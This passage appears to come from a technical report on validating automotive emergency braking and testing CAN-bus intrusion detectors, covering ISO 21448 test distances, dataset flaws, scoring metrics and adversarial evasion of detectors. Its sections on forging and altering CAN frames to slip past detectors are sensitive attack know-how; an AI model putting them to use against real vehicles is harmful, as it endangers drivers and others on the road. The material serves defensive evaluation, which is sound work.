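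The calculation is somewhat too pessimistic, because most attacks last longer than one window. The detector could wait for three suspicious windows in a row before raising an alarm. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would become 1 in a trillion. But an unusual, harmless driving situation also lasts several seconds, so false alarms tend to come in clusters. Developers therefore have to count how often three occur in a row in recorded traffic rather than multiply the rates. Waiting also delays the alarm by two seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres.

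An average rate can also hide the most important failure in the example car. A detector might raise a false alarm at every genuine emergency stop and at no other time. If a car makes one such stop in ten years, the detector raises only a tenth of the false alarms allowed by a target of one a year, but it blocks every genuine emergency brake request. A detector that can block frames therefore needs a separate limit on the share of genuine brake requests it blocks. Showing with 95% confidence that this share is below 1% takes about 300 real or staged stops with none blocked.

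### How ISO 21448 turns harm into kilometres

Under ISO 21448, developers argue that they have met their acceptance criterion by reaching a validation target, such as driving a set distance without unwarranted braking.

*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) lists the justifications the standard accepts for a criterion. Developers can argue that the system is at least as safe as existing ones, that it prevents more harm than it causes (which the industry calls a positive risk balance), that they have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, or that the risk is small compared with people's natural risk of dying. The paper also notes that the standard does not require anyone to quantify the risk.

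Its annexes do contain a numerical example for unwarranted AEB braking, reconstructed in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark is how often human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Dividing the distance all vehicles travel in a year by the number of these collisions gives the average distance between them. AEB must not brake without cause more often than once in that distance.

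Most unwarranted brakings do not end in a collision, which makes this benchmark strict. But it also overstates the benefit of AEB, because AEB cannot prevent every rear-end collision that humans cause, and this makes the benchmark more lenient.

Developers can account for harmless brakings by working backwards from injuries. Suppose they tolerate one injury from unwarranted braking per 100 million kilometres. In one case in five another vehicle is close behind, in one in four of those its driver cannot stop in time, and one in five of the resulting collisions injures somebody. Then

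tolerable braking rate = (1 per 100 million km) / (1/5 × 1/4 × 1/5) = 1 per million km

By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate takes about 3 million kilometres of driving without unwarranted braking. Demonstrating the injury rate directly would take 300 million kilometres.

Putze and colleagues criticise the standard's version of this calculation for leaving out some of the dependencies between the probabilities, and for ignoring that several kinds of dangerous behaviour can cause the same injury and have to share the same limit. They also object that it treats the probabilities as known from field data, regardless of the system. They are mainly concerned with higher levels of automation, but this last objection also applies to AEB, because the following driver's chance of stopping depends on how hard and how long the car in front brakes. If an update makes AEB brake harder and the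 following driver's chance of failing to stop rises from one in four to one in two, the tolerable rate of unwarranted braking falls by half.

In general, the required test distance is −ln(α)/A, where A is the tolerable rate and α is the chance that a function exactly at the limit passes by luck. At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and the numerator is about 3. ISO 21448 does not specify a confidence level. Betschinske and colleagues report that the standard's example uses 67% and that 99% would take 4.6 times the distance, but a factor of 4.6 corresponds to an initial level of 63%. At 63%, one million clean kilometres would be enough for the target above, but a function exactly at the limit would pass 37% of the time. An assessor therefore needs the confidence level as well as the distance to judge how strong the evidence is.

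Good functions often fail the 95% test. A function that brakes without cause once every 3 million kilometres on average does so at a third of the target rate, yet it has a 63% chance of at least one such event during the test. The team can decide in advance to allow one event, which raises the required distance to about 4.7 million kilometres. It must not extend a failed test until the average looks acceptable, because every extension gives a substandard function another chance to pass.

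Betschinske and colleagues also assessed ways to shorten such tests, including simulation and reusing data from earlier systems, and found that none could fully replace road testing. The supplier Continental funded the work and employs some of the authors. A substitute would save Continental money, which makes the conclusion more credible.

### Risk budgets in BMW's safety integrity framework

The 2025 safety integrity framework by Werling and colleagues also starts from injuries, but it gives each dangerous scenario its own share of the tolerable risk. Their overall criterion is a positive risk balance. The system must cause fewer injuries per hour than human drivers at each of three levels of severity, with a safety margin. In their example, which uses invented figures, human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries in a billion hours, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. For scenarios that last only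 a moment, the risk is

injury rate = scenario rate × P(wrong behaviour) × P(collision) × P(injury)

They apply this to a stopped vehicle that partly blocks the lane. The car meets one every 50 hours and will certainly hit it if the system does not react. Each collision has a one in ten chance of being fatal. To stay within the limit of one fatal event per billion hours, the system may fail in only one in 2 million of these encounters (5 × 10⁻⁷).

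Werling and colleagues say that demonstrating this would take about 2 million encounters without a failure. They estimate the failure probability as (failures + 1)/(trials + 2), which is its expected value after the test if every value was equally likely beforehand. Using a 95% upper bound instead would take three times as many encounters. Neither test is feasible, so they propose using three sensor channels (camera, radar and lidar) and braking when at least two detect the obstacle.

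The paper illustrates the benefit with a hypothetical test of 1,000 pedestrian encounters, in which three sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians respectively. The paper's formula gives failure probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Getting the same estimate by testing the combined system would take about 100,000 encounters.

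This hundredfold reduction depends entirely on the sensors failing independently. If some condition blinds two sensors at once in one encounter in 1,000, the system fails about 90 times as often as the calculation predicts. A test of 1,000 encounters without a joint failure cannot rule this out, because the upper bound on the joint failure rate is still 3 in 1,000. Werling and colleagues' framework explicitly models shared causes of failure. For example, radar and lidar can both have trouble separating stationary objects from the background. But the evidence for independence has to come from the design of the sensors and from tests in conditions that might affect several of them.

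For driver assistance, a budget of this kind suits unwarranted braking better than missed pedestrians. Unwarranted braking is a harm that AEB adds. When AEB misses a pedestrian, the driver is in roughly the same position as she would be without it, unless she has come to rely on it. Developers can therefore derive the limit on unwarranted braking from how much harm is tolerable, but they have to base the target for misses largely on the tests the car must pass and the benefit they claim for AEB.

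### Choosing the threshold

Moving the threshold trades misses against false brakings. If the function's score is the probability p that a collision will happen without intervention, braking has the lower expected cost when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

where C_false is the cost of an unwarranted braking and C_miss the cost of a miss. A team that considers a miss 50 times as costly should brake once p exceeds about 2%.

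But teams should not apply this formula directly to a neural network's score. *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) notes that modern networks are often poorly calibrated, meaning that a score of 2% does not correspond to a collision in 2% of cases. It is safer to measure both error rates at a range of thresholds, discard the thresholds that cause more unwarranted braking than the limit allows, and choose the remaining one with the fewest misses.

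A function can also use different thresholds for different responses. In *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, Betschinske and Peters (2025) simulated a simple AEB on recorded traffic. It braked partially when the time to collision fell below 1.6 seconds and fully below 0.6 seconds. They evaluated 210 partial and 40 full braking interventions. The looser threshold triggers far more often, which is easier to justify when the response is mild.

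Requiring confirmation from several sensor scans has a similar effect to raising the threshold. In simulations of crossing traffic, the emergency brake in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) braked in 1.12% of 71,497 harmless trials, but it failed to brake in 24% of the collisions it could have avoided. In trials with a braking vehicle ahead, it missed almost no avoidable collisions. It braked in 4 of the 18 harmless trials of that kind (22%), but with so few trials the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 48%.

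A better model can reduce both kinds of error. Wang and colleagues at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto compared a learned AEB system with the company's rule-based version in simulation. The learned system scored 67.8 out of 100 for avoiding or softening collisions, compared with 47.5 for the rule-based one, and 97.7 for avoiding needless braking, compared with 96.2.

Wang and colleagues then ran a version trained on more data for 10 million kilometres without letting it brake, while experts reviewed every trigger. The experts judged more than 100 triggers justified for each false one. The false-alarm rate per kilometre cannot be calculated from this ratio because Wang and colleagues do not report the number of triggers. At a ratio of 100 to 1, 1,000 triggers would mean about one false trigger per million kilometres, and 10,000 would mean about one per 100,000. Reviewing triggers also cannot reveal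 hazards the model missed.

The count of false triggers also depends on how they are defined. Betschinske and Peters distinguish definitions based on what the user expects, how dangerous the situation was, and whether a collision would otherwise have happened. If AEB brakes for a child who runs towards the road and stops at the kerb, the braking may be justified under the first two definitions but false under the third. Reviewers can also approve a reaction to a nonexistent object if the scene looked dangerous for another reason. A target of one unwarranted braking per million kilometres is therefore incomplete until the team defines "unwarranted", preferably before anyone looks at the recordings.

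### When the test does not resemble the road

All of these bounds assume that test conditions occur about as often as they do in use. In Betschinske and Peters's simulation, the AEB never braked on motorway recordings covering 35,961 kilometres of driving, but it braked 169 times in 602 kilometres at intersections. The system was deliberately simple, and the counts include justified brakings. Even so, motorway tests alone would have put its braking rate below one per 12,000 kilometres, although it braked about once every 3.6 kilometres at intersections.

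More kilometres on the same roads would not have corrected the error. Developers need to match the mix of roads, weather and traffic to expected use, or test each condition separately. Separate tests need more data, because a target met in one condition may not hold in another. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) identifies whether targets hold across conditions as a gap in earlier work on performance targets. Staged tests alone cannot fill that gap. The US Department of Transportation's 2023 AEB proposal contained two false-activation tests, one with a steel plate on the road and one with the car passing between parked vehicles. Passing both shows that AEB can handle two known problems, but does not give a false-activation rate per million kilometres.

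Independence is also doubtful when the data come from few cars. Nine hundred hours in one car contain as many decisions as nine hours in each of 100 cars, but they may cover only one driver's habits and one set of sensors. Data from the 100 cars are better evidence about the fleet, although nine hours in each may miss rare situations such as a winter cold start.

For intrusion detection, the bound on misses has a further weakness because attackers choose what they send. A 99% detection rate applies to the attacks in the test, and an attacker who finds one of the remaining 1% can use it every time. When Hossain and Moriano made small changes to the data in malicious frames, all five of the models they tested missed more attacks. They made the demanding assumption that the attacker fully knows the detector, but repeating trials with unchanged attacks would never have revealed the weakness.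 A miss target therefore has to specify what the attacker can access and what they know about the detector.

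## Choosing data and measuring an intrusion detector

An intrusion detector's error rates depend on the traffic and attacks in the test as much as on the detector itself. Before testing, a team has to decide where the traffic comes from, how to produce the attacks, which cars to use, how to divide the data and what counts as one decision. A poor choice on any of these can give a useless detector a score above 99%.

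### Traffic, attacks and cars

Harmless traffic can come from a real car or from a program. Synthetic traffic is cheap to produce and reveals no trade secrets, but it contains only the patterns programmed into it. SynCAN, a widely used synthetic dataset from Bosch, has few signals, and they behave much alike. Koltai and colleagues compared it with recordings from a real car, which had far more signals with much more varied behaviour.

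Real recordings can also leave out ordinary conditions. For *can-train-and-test*, Lampe and Meng (2023) recorded cars both on the road and in accessory mode, with the engine off and some electronics on. Many ECUs send no messages in that mode, so a detector trained only on driving would probably raise repeated false alarms whenever someone sat in a parked car listening to the radio.

Researchers can produce attacks live or by editing a recording of traffic. In a live attack they send forged frames to a real car, so the recording shows how the other ECUs and any defences in the car react. When Lampe and Meng sent forged frames too quickly, a 2016 Chevrolet Silverado shut their device out of the bus within seconds, while a 2011 Impala rarely did.

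Editing a file of harmless traffic is safer, and the researcher knows exactly which frames are forged. It also suits manufacturers, who have plenty of normal traffic but few attacks. *Alleviating Attack Data Scarcity* (2025) describes a generator, developed for the truck maker Scania, that turns normal recordings into fabrication, masquerade, suspension and replay attacks. (In a replay attack, the attacker resends genuine frames captured earlier.)

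The drawback is that neither the bus nor the car responds to the edit. On a real bus, an extra frame delays other frames, and a forged value can change what other ECUs do. If an attacker forges the wheel speed, the transmission may use the false value, and its own frames will then match the forged speed. In an edited file, the transmission's frames still match the true speed. A content-based detector can detect this mismatch, which might not exist in a real attack.

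For safety, researchers often run live attacks on a stationary car. In Car-Hacking, the most widely used dataset, the harmless network traffic comes from a moving car, but the attacks took place in a parked car with the engine running. A model can therefore do well on this data partly by telling a parked car from a moving one. For ROAD, another dataset, researchers put the car on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. Lampe and Meng instead carried out many of their attacks on rural roads.

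Most datasets also cover only one vehicle, so they can't show whether a method works on another model with different identifiers and signals.

| Dataset | Contents | Main known flaw |
|---|---|---|
| OTIDS (2017) | Kia Soul; flooding, random frames, impersonation | Documented attack times don't match the data; the impersonation leaves genuine frames on the bus |
| Car-Hacking (2018) | Hyundai Sonata; flooding, random frames, forged gear and engine speed | Attacks on a parked car, harmless traffic from driving |
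| SynCAN (2019) | Synthetic signals; flooding, replay, suspension, changed values | Few signals, all much alike; no raw frames |
| ROAD (2020) | One car; random frames, forged signals, masquerades | Rollers instead of roads; masquerades made by editing |
| CrySyS (2023) | One car in town, on country roads and on motorways; fabrication and masquerade | Only about 2.5 hours of harmless traffic; attacks on two signals, speed and engine revolutions |
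| can-train-and-test (2023) | Four cars; nine kinds of attack | Some attacks simulated by replaying traffic, which alters the intervals; none silences the genuine sender |

*A comprehensive guide to CAN IDS data* (2020), the paper that introduced ROAD, documented many of the flaws in older datasets. ROAD's masquerade attacks are also flawed, because the researchers sent forged frames alongside the genuine ones, which they deleted from the file afterwards. The timing looks right for a masquerade, but the other ECUs were reacting to a mixture of true and false values.

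*CarDS* (2026), a dataset released in March, is closer to what a modern car produces but covers only one vehicle. It contains just over nine hours of traffic from a 2020 electric car with ten CAN and six Ethernet buses.

All six datasets in the table have a more basic limitation for the example car. Their attacks that forge a particular signal usually target speed, engine revolutions, gear, coolant temperature or a light, so a manufacturer has to stage its own attack to test whether its detector catches a forged "no braking" frame.

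### Dividing the data and counting decisions

Successive frames with the same identifier are often nearly identical. If a team shuffles all its frames and sets aside a fifth for testing, almost every test frame has a near-copy in the training data, and a model can succeed by memorising. The team can avoid this by splitting the data by recording, so that each drive is entirely in either the training data or the test data.

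Other clues can remain after that split. In Lampe and Meng's example, a team records harmless traffic on 12 September and attacks on 13 September, so a model could separate the two by date. To prevent this, Lampe and Meng shifted every recording to start on 1 January 2022 and kept the intervals between frames unchanged.

The strictest split keeps whole vehicles and attack types out of training. Lampe and Meng's dataset comes with four tests that combine a familiar or unfamiliar car with familiar or unfamiliar attack types. In one set of results, Extra Trees, a model made of many decision trees, found 30% of the attack frames when both the car and the attack types were familiar. On an unfamiliar car with familiar attack types, it found none, although its accuracy fell only from 99.2% to 97.4%.

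Teams also have to decide whether to score single frames or windows of time. Koltai and colleagues count a window as an attack if it contains at least one malicious frame. Their one-second windows hold about 1,600 frames, so a detector that raises a single alarm gets full credit for a window with hundreds of forged frames. They warn that this can inflate measured performance.

Window length also changes the proportion of windows that contain attacks. In DAGA, a set of recordings from a Volvo V40, attacks are so frequent that every window longer than a second contains one.

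The right unit to score depends on what the car does with the alarm. One-second windows may be good enough if the car only logs alarms, but a detector that blocks frames has to score each frame to identify which ones to block.

Harmless frames sent during an attack are also hard to score. A flood delays genuine frames, and a detector may flag one for arriving late. Counting this as a false alarm seems harsh, since an attack was under way. *Data-Centric Automotive Cybersecurity*, a 2025 thesis from the Technical University of Denmark, proposes separating such side effects of attacks from genuine false positives. But if the detector blocks frames, blocking a genuine brake request does the same harm during an attack as at any other time.

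### Balanced accuracy, F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient

Every score comes from four counts. True positives (TP) are attacks that the detector flags and false negatives (FN) are attacks it misses. False positives (FP) are false alarms, and true negatives (TN) are harmless frames or windows that it lets pass. The detection rate is TPR = TP / (TP + FN), and the share of harmless traffic that passes is TNR = TN / (TN + FP). Studies of intrusion detectors often combine the counts in one of three ways:

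balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) / 2

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Balanced accuracy gives attacks and harmless traffic equal weight, so a detector that always raises an alarm, or never does, gets 50%. F1 ignores true negatives. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts and runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means the alarms are uncorrelated with the attacks. Koltai and colleagues report the MCC as a percentage.

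These scores can differ widely. On the DAGA data, the detector MBA-OCSVM got an F1 of 97.8%, a balanced accuracy of 56.6% and an MCC of 10%. These three scores imply that about 98% of the test units were attacks, and that the detector flagged 97% of the attacks but also about 84% of the harmless units. A detector that flagged every unit would have had a higher F1, 99.1%.

F1 and MCC also depend on how common attacks are in the test. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless frames. If half the frames are attacks, its F1 is 97% and its MCC 94%. If one frame in 1,000 is an attack, the same detector has an F1 of 16% and an MCC of 29%. Its balanced accuracy is 97% in both cases, even though most of its alarms are false in the second. The number of false alarms per hour of driving is therefore still needed alongside these scores.

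Calculating F1 separately for attacks and harmless traffic, then averaging the two in proportion to their numbers, can also hide missed attacks. Some rows in Lampe and Meng's tables appear to use this weighted average. In their test with an unfamiliar car and unfamiliar attacks, the best model was a clustering method called BIRCH, with an accuracy of 0.9990 and an F1 of 0.9984. A detector that never raised an alarm would get the same figures under weighted averaging, because only about one frame in 1,000 was an attack. BIRCH's scores in the other three tests fit the same pattern.

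Other rows in the same tables give the F1 for attacks alone. Extra Trees scored 0.44 on the familiar car and familiar attacks, which looks far worse than BIRCH's 0.98, even though Extra Trees was finding attacks and BIRCH may have found none. The dataset is still useful, but the model ranking published with it is unreliable.

Koltai and colleagues found a plainer error while trying to reproduce SAIDuCANT, a detector that Olufowobi and colleagues published in 2020. The 2020 paper's results table appeared to have the true positives and true negatives swapped. Harmless frames usually far outnumber attacks, so the swap can make a mediocre result look excellent. Suppose a test has 1,000 attack frames and 99,000 harmless ones, and a detector catches 500 attacks and raises 500 false alarms. Its F1 is 50%, but swapping the two counts raises it to 99.5%.

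SAIDuCANT's developers confirmed the inconsistency, and Koltai and colleagues left the method out of their comparison. By then the SAIDuCANT paper was already widely cited. Readers can often catch this kind of mistake, because true positives plus false negatives must equal the number of attacks in the dataset.

### Five detectors on seven datasets

In June 2026 Koltai and colleagues published the broadest of these comparisons. They tested five methods on seven public datasets and trained the models only on benign traffic, so none could learn what the attacks looked like.

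The researchers tested three of the methods on injected frames. FlowNGram learns which sequences of identifiers normally occur. MBA-OCSVM draws a boundary around normal traffic, based on identifiers, frequencies and other statistics. AssocRules learns which signal ranges tend to occur together. The researchers tested the other two methods, CANet and CANShield, which reconstruct signals with neural networks, on changed signal values. The table gives the MCC in percent. Because the attacks differ, scores in the last two columns are not comparable with those in the first three.

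| Data | AssocRules | FlowNGram | MBA-OCSVM | CANet | CANShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIDS | 0.0 | 0.0 | 77.6 | – | – |
| Opel Astra | 0.2 | 19.2 | 80.8 | – | – |
| Renault Clio | 88.4 | 22.0 | 85.3 | – | – |
| Laboratory test bench | 45.3 | 26.3 | 80.6 | – | – |
| Car-Hacking | 97.9 | 46.9 | 96.3 | – | – |
| DAGA | 56.2 | 99.6 | 10.1 | – | – |
| ROAD | 27.0 | 11.6 | 93.3 | 17.2 | 50.2 |
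| CrySyS | 96.7 | 89.1 | 94.4 | 27.0 | 11.8 |
| SynCAN | – | – | – | 85.9 | 83.7 |

Each method did well on the data from its original evaluation. FlowNGram was almost perfect on DAGA but poor on nearly every other dataset. MBA-OCSVM was the most consistent of the three but failed on DAGA. Someone comparing these two on a single dataset could have concluded that either was far better, depending on the dataset.

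CANShield's balanced accuracy fell from 91% on SynCAN to 76% on ROAD and 59% on CrySyS. The last figure is not much better than the 50% that a detector would score by never raising an alarm. Koltai and colleagues suspect that SynCAN is too easy because it has few signals and they are similar. CANet merges all its signals into one shared estimate, which may work less well when the signals behave very differently, but they did not test this hypothesis separately.

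*Automotive Controller Area Network (CAN) Bus Intrusion Dataset v2* (2019) contains the Opel, Renault and test bench data, with identical attacks applied to each. AssocRules got an F1 of 30% on the Opel and 89% on the Renault. These scores understate the gap, because its MCC on the Opel was 0.2%, which means its alarms had almost no correlation with the attacks. Since the attacks were the same, the most likely cause is a difference in the cars' normal traffic. MBA-OCSVM varied much less, with an F1 of 79% on the Opel and 85% on the Renault.

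A manufacturer therefore can't apply a validation result from one vehicle type to another, even if the detector and the attacks are the same. It needs to run at least a smaller test on each type.

Koltai and colleagues also grouped the results by kind of attack. The figures here are F1 in percent:

| Attack | AssocRules | FlowNGram | MBA-OCSVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding | 86.1 | 40.7 | 94.2 |
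| Random frames | 79.0 | 14.6 | 43.1 |
| Injection under a chosen identifier | 65.2 | 29.0 | 90.4 |
| Manipulation of a chosen signal | 69.7 | 36.5 | 33.8 |
| Diagnostic commands | 53.2 | 20.4 | 50.3 |
| Replay | 50.7 | 26.3 | 2.7 |
| Suspension | 13.5 | 3.9 | 6.2 |

FlowNGram's results are surprising because flooding and random frames disrupt the order of identifiers, which is what it models. The belief that such methods easily detect fabrication attacks may be due in large part to the datasets their developers used.

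All three methods did badly on suspension, which would silence the camera's ECU in the example car. The scoring may be part of the problem, because suspension removes frames and a rule that looks for malicious frames in a window has nothing to count. Suspension itself is not hard to detect, since a simple timer can show when a camera frame due every 20 milliseconds has stopped arriving.

The study's main limitation is that it used default settings and little tuning. Koltai and colleagues argue that a detector needing laborious adjustment for every car would be hard to deploy. They did try other settings for the two neural networks and describe the improvements as minor, but CANShield's gains were larger than that suggests. The best settings raised its MCC from 50% to 68% on ROAD and from 12% to 20% on CrySyS. Even with those settings, about four in five of its alarms on CrySyS were false.

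The choice of thresholds, by contrast, favours the detectors. For methods that produce a score, the researchers chose the threshold with the best F1, which requires knowing which traffic is malicious, but a carmaker has to set the threshold before the attack. The tuning experiments instead set CANet's threshold at a fixed quantile, and its F1 on CrySyS never exceeded 6.4%, compared with 30.8% in the main results.

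The datasets also differ in car, attacks and recording method at once, so except for the Opel and Renault, the study cannot show which difference matters. These limits affect how large the drops are, but even a few reversals in the ranking show that testing on a single dataset can mislead.

### Models that learn the dataset

Such reversals may occur because models learn quirks of a dataset. To look for direct evidence of this, Lazeski, Zohner and colleagues in Darmstadt (2026) trained decision trees on common datasets in *On the Real-World Applicability of Automotive CAN Intrusion Detection Systems*. A decision tree classifies each frame through a series of yes-or-no questions, so a person can read exactly what it has learned. The researchers then asked whether those rules would work against a realistic attacker.

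Many of the datasets contained only simple attacks that are easy to tell from normal traffic, so the decision trees relied on statistical peculiarities of each dataset rather than on what makes a frame malicious. For example, if every flooding frame in a hypothetical dataset has identifier 000 and a payload of zeros, a tree can get a perfect score by checking only the identifier, but it would miss flooding frames that used a different one.

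The work is preliminary and covers only detectors that classify single frames as harmless or malicious. It shows that a model can use shortcuts to solve these datasets, not that every model trained on them does. Even so, a model that scores highly on them may be relying on a shortcut.

Shortcuts are harder to spot in a deep learning detector because people can't read how it reaches a decision, as they can with a decision tree. Tian and Wang (2026) argue in *Explainable AI for Network Intrusion Detection in Modern In-Vehicle Networks* that this opacity makes such detectors less suitable for safety-critical use in cars, and present a pipeline for explaining the detectors' decisions.

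Better datasets could expose these shortcuts. *can-sleuth* (Kidmose, Kidmose and Meng, 2025) ran sixteen machine learning detectors on each of six datasets. Version 1.5 of can-train-and-test could reveal when a detector was too specialised in one type of vehicle, because it includes tests on unfamiliar cars. Three datasets from an Italian group, including DAGA, could not reveal this. Car-Hacking and a related dataset had about a tenth as much data, which may be too little for complex models.

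Kidmose and colleagues also argue that a good dataset should separate strong detectors from weak ones, which they measure by the standard deviation of the F1 scores. It was 0.239 for can-train-and-test and between 0.182 and 0.233 for the others. This is weak support, because the lead over the next dataset is only 0.006 and a wide spread doesn't show that the top detectors would also do best on the road. Kidmose and colleagues were also assessing a dataset they had helped to create. Their case for testing on unfamiliar cars is much stronger, and the Opel and Renault results support it independently.

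### Specifications or learned models

Lazeski and colleagues conclude that detectors should build on vehicle specifications and domain knowledge, combined with machine learning. The manufacturer already knows the identifiers, rates and value ranges that fixed rules check. These rules need no attack data, so quirks in an attack dataset can't affect them.

The other argument for rules is that they can produce fewer false alarms. *can-logic* proposes alarms only for events that practically never happen without an attack. Such rules can still raise false alarms if the people writing them forget an ordinary condition, such as accessory mode, in which a missing frame is normal. *Towards Practical Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) derives its rules from attack-free traffic, which reduces the manual work but makes the rules depend on how complete that traffic is.

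The argument for learned models is that they can detect attacks that break no written rule, such as a wheel speed faked in a masquerade attack, which is suspicious only because it doesn't fit the other signals. Engineers could write down some of the relationships between signals, but probably not all of them for every driving situation.

The Darmstadt findings also apply less directly to models trained on benign traffic alone. CANShield trains without attack examples, so it cannot memorise them, but it can still learn quirks of the normal recordings. Its results on CrySyS show that avoiding attack data does not guarantee a reliable method.

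On the current evidence, specifications are a better foundation for an intrusion detector than learned models. Rules should handle unknown identifiers, impossible values, wrong rates and missing frames, which account for most of the attacks in the public datasets. A learned model should be judged by what it adds to these rules. The most informative test would remove every attack the rules already catch, then measure how many of the others the model detects and how many extra false alarms it raises. Published results rarely include this comparison, and a model with 99% accuracy might detect no attacks that a list of permitted identifiers and a timer would miss.

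### Reading a claim of 99% accuracy

*SecCAN* (2025), which describes a CAN controller with a built-in detector, gives a typical headline figure. Its accuracy on Car-Hacking data was 99.993%, or 11 errors in 150,000 frames. A reader who comes across such a figure can ask:

1. What would a detector score if it never raised an alarm, or always did?
2. Which attacks were in the test? SecCAN's figure covers flooding and random frames, which are among the easiest to detect. It is no evidence about masquerade attacks.
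3. Were the attacks live, and was the car moving? In Car-Hacking they were live, but the car was parked.
4. Did the team split the data by frame, by recording or by vehicle? A random split by frame allows near-copies of the training data into the test.
5. Does the score refer to frames or windows? For windows, the reader also needs their length and the share that contain attacks.
6. Do the four counts add up? TP + FN should equal the number of attacks, and recall should refer to attacks alone. If recall and accuracy are identical to four digits, the paper has probably averaged over both classes.
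7. Who set the threshold, and on which data? A threshold chosen on the test data makes the result look better than it would be in use.
8. How many hours of harmless driving did the test include, and how many false alarms occurred? At 1,600 frames a second, 150,000 frames last about a minute and a half.
9. Does the result hold on a second car, after no more adjustment than the manufacturer is prepared to make for each model?
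10. How well would a few fixed rules have done on the same data?

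## Testing an intrusion detector against an attacker who adapts

The attacks in the public datasets are not tailored to any particular detector. A real attacker who suspects a car has a detector can alter the forged frames until the detector classifies them as harmless. Researchers call this an evasion attack and the altered frames adversarial inputs.

Small changes to an attack can let it past detectors that caught the original. In *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025) tested six detectors, all of which caught every forged engine-speed frame from the Car-Hacking dataset. After the researchers altered the frames, five of the six caught only 15%. The average alteration was less than 0.5% of a signal's full range. A longer test on the original recording would not have revealed this weakness.

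### What the attacker knows

Researchers classify these attackers by their knowledge of the detector. Longari and colleagues use three levels:

| Level | What the attacker has | Where it could come from |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model, its parameters and its training data | An insider, or a deep compromise of the system |
| Grey-box | The training data, but not the model | A data leak |
| Black-box | Neither | The attacker's own recordings from a similar car |

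At every level, the attacker already controls a device or ECU on the target car's bus and can add or remove frames. A white-box attacker can develop the attack against the detector itself. The others train a substitute model, called a surrogate, and hope that frames that evade it also evade the real detector.

Longari and colleagues consider the black-box attacker the most realistic. That may be too optimistic for a mass-produced car, because anyone who buys one and manages to extract the detector from its gateway has white-box knowledge of the detector in every car with the same software.

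The meaning of "black-box" also varies between papers. In *On the Resilience of Machine Learning-Based IDS for Automotive Networks* (Zenden, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the black-box attacker can see the detector's verdict on each frame and train a surrogate model on those verdicts. That access is plausible if the car visibly reacts to alarms, but much less so if the car only sends them to the manufacturer.

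### Why CAN makes evasion harder

Much of the research on adversarial inputs concerns images, where a small change to the pixels can fool a model without a person noticing. An attacker has less freedom to change a frame on the bus, because its identifier and length have to stay the same and each signal must remain a whole number that fits into its bits. Some frames also carry a counter or an extra checksum in their data, which the receiving ECU may check. The attacker can alter only the forged frames, although many detectors classify them together with the genuine frames around them.

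Timing is another obstacle for the attacker, because searching for an alteration requires running a model many times and the next frame may be due within milliseconds. Longari and colleagues tested whether an attacker could prepare the frames in advance. For two of the 12 identifiers they studied, both carrying slowly varying signals, prepared sequences often worked at many other points in the traffic. For the other ten, they rarely worked unless the preceding traffic was almost identical to the original. A brake-request frame that nearly always contains "no braking" varies even less than those slow signals, so the developers of the example car shouldn't count on timing to protect it.

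The altered frame must also still do what the attacker wants. Suppose an attacker forges a speed of zero while the car is travelling at 80 km/h. Changing the forged value to 79 km/h will probably get it past the detector, but a speed that close to the true one no longer has the effect the attacker wanted. A brake request is even harder to alter without losing its effect, because it may be a single bit that is either on or off.

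The masquerade with "no braking" needs no alteration because its content is already normal. Testing altered frames therefore does not replace testing whether the detector can catch this attack unaltered.

### Six detectors at three levels of knowledge

Longari and colleagues based most of their results on ReCAN, a dataset with over two hours of city and motorway traffic from an Alfa Romeo Giulia. It contains no attacks, so the researchers generated five kinds: random values, two kinds of gradual change to one signal, and two kinds of replay. Four of the six detectors were recurrent networks that predict the next frame from the previous 39. The other two were autoencoders: a simple one that processes single frames, and CANdito, a larger one that reconstructs windows of 40 frames.

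| Attacker | Largest fall in detection rate on ReCAN | Average fall with the strongest method, both datasets |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | 60 percentage points | 31 points |
| Grey-box | 39 points | 10 points |
| Black-box | 43 points | 10 points |

Each of the largest falls is the worst result from many combinations of attack, surrogate and detector, so the black-box figure can exceed the grey-box one. The averages are more informative. Knowing the exact model tripled the average damage, while having its training data made almost no difference. However, the black-box attacker had an advantage because the surrogate and the detector learned from the same vehicle. The researchers simulated the "similar car" by splitting each dataset in two.

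The 60-point fall occurred with random values, where the most altered signal in each frame moved by about three quarters of its range on average. Random frames aren't meant to produce a particular effect, so they can be altered this much without defeating their purpose, and the result is weak evidence about targeted attacks. A result for gradual changes is more worrying, because one detector's detection rate fell from 63% to 12% with an average alteration of just 13% of the signal's range.

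Even there, some of the evasions were harmless. Longari and colleagues plotted examples in which the altered signal still did roughly what the attacker intended, and others in which it nearly matched what the genuine ECU would have sent. They did not count how often each happened, but the harmless evasions mean that the falls in detection overstate how many attacks went undetected and still worked.

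Altering attacks sometimes made them easier to detect. This makes sense for replay attacks, because any change to a genuine frame can make it look less normal. The simple autoencoder caught essentially no unaltered replayed frames, but up to 7% of altered ones.

The largest increases, of 12 to 17 points, are less convincing. They appear for a gradual change to zero, in rows where the average alteration rounds to 0.00. Such a small alteration probably did not make four different detectors so much better. A mismatch between the attacks in the original and altered tests seems a more likely explanation.

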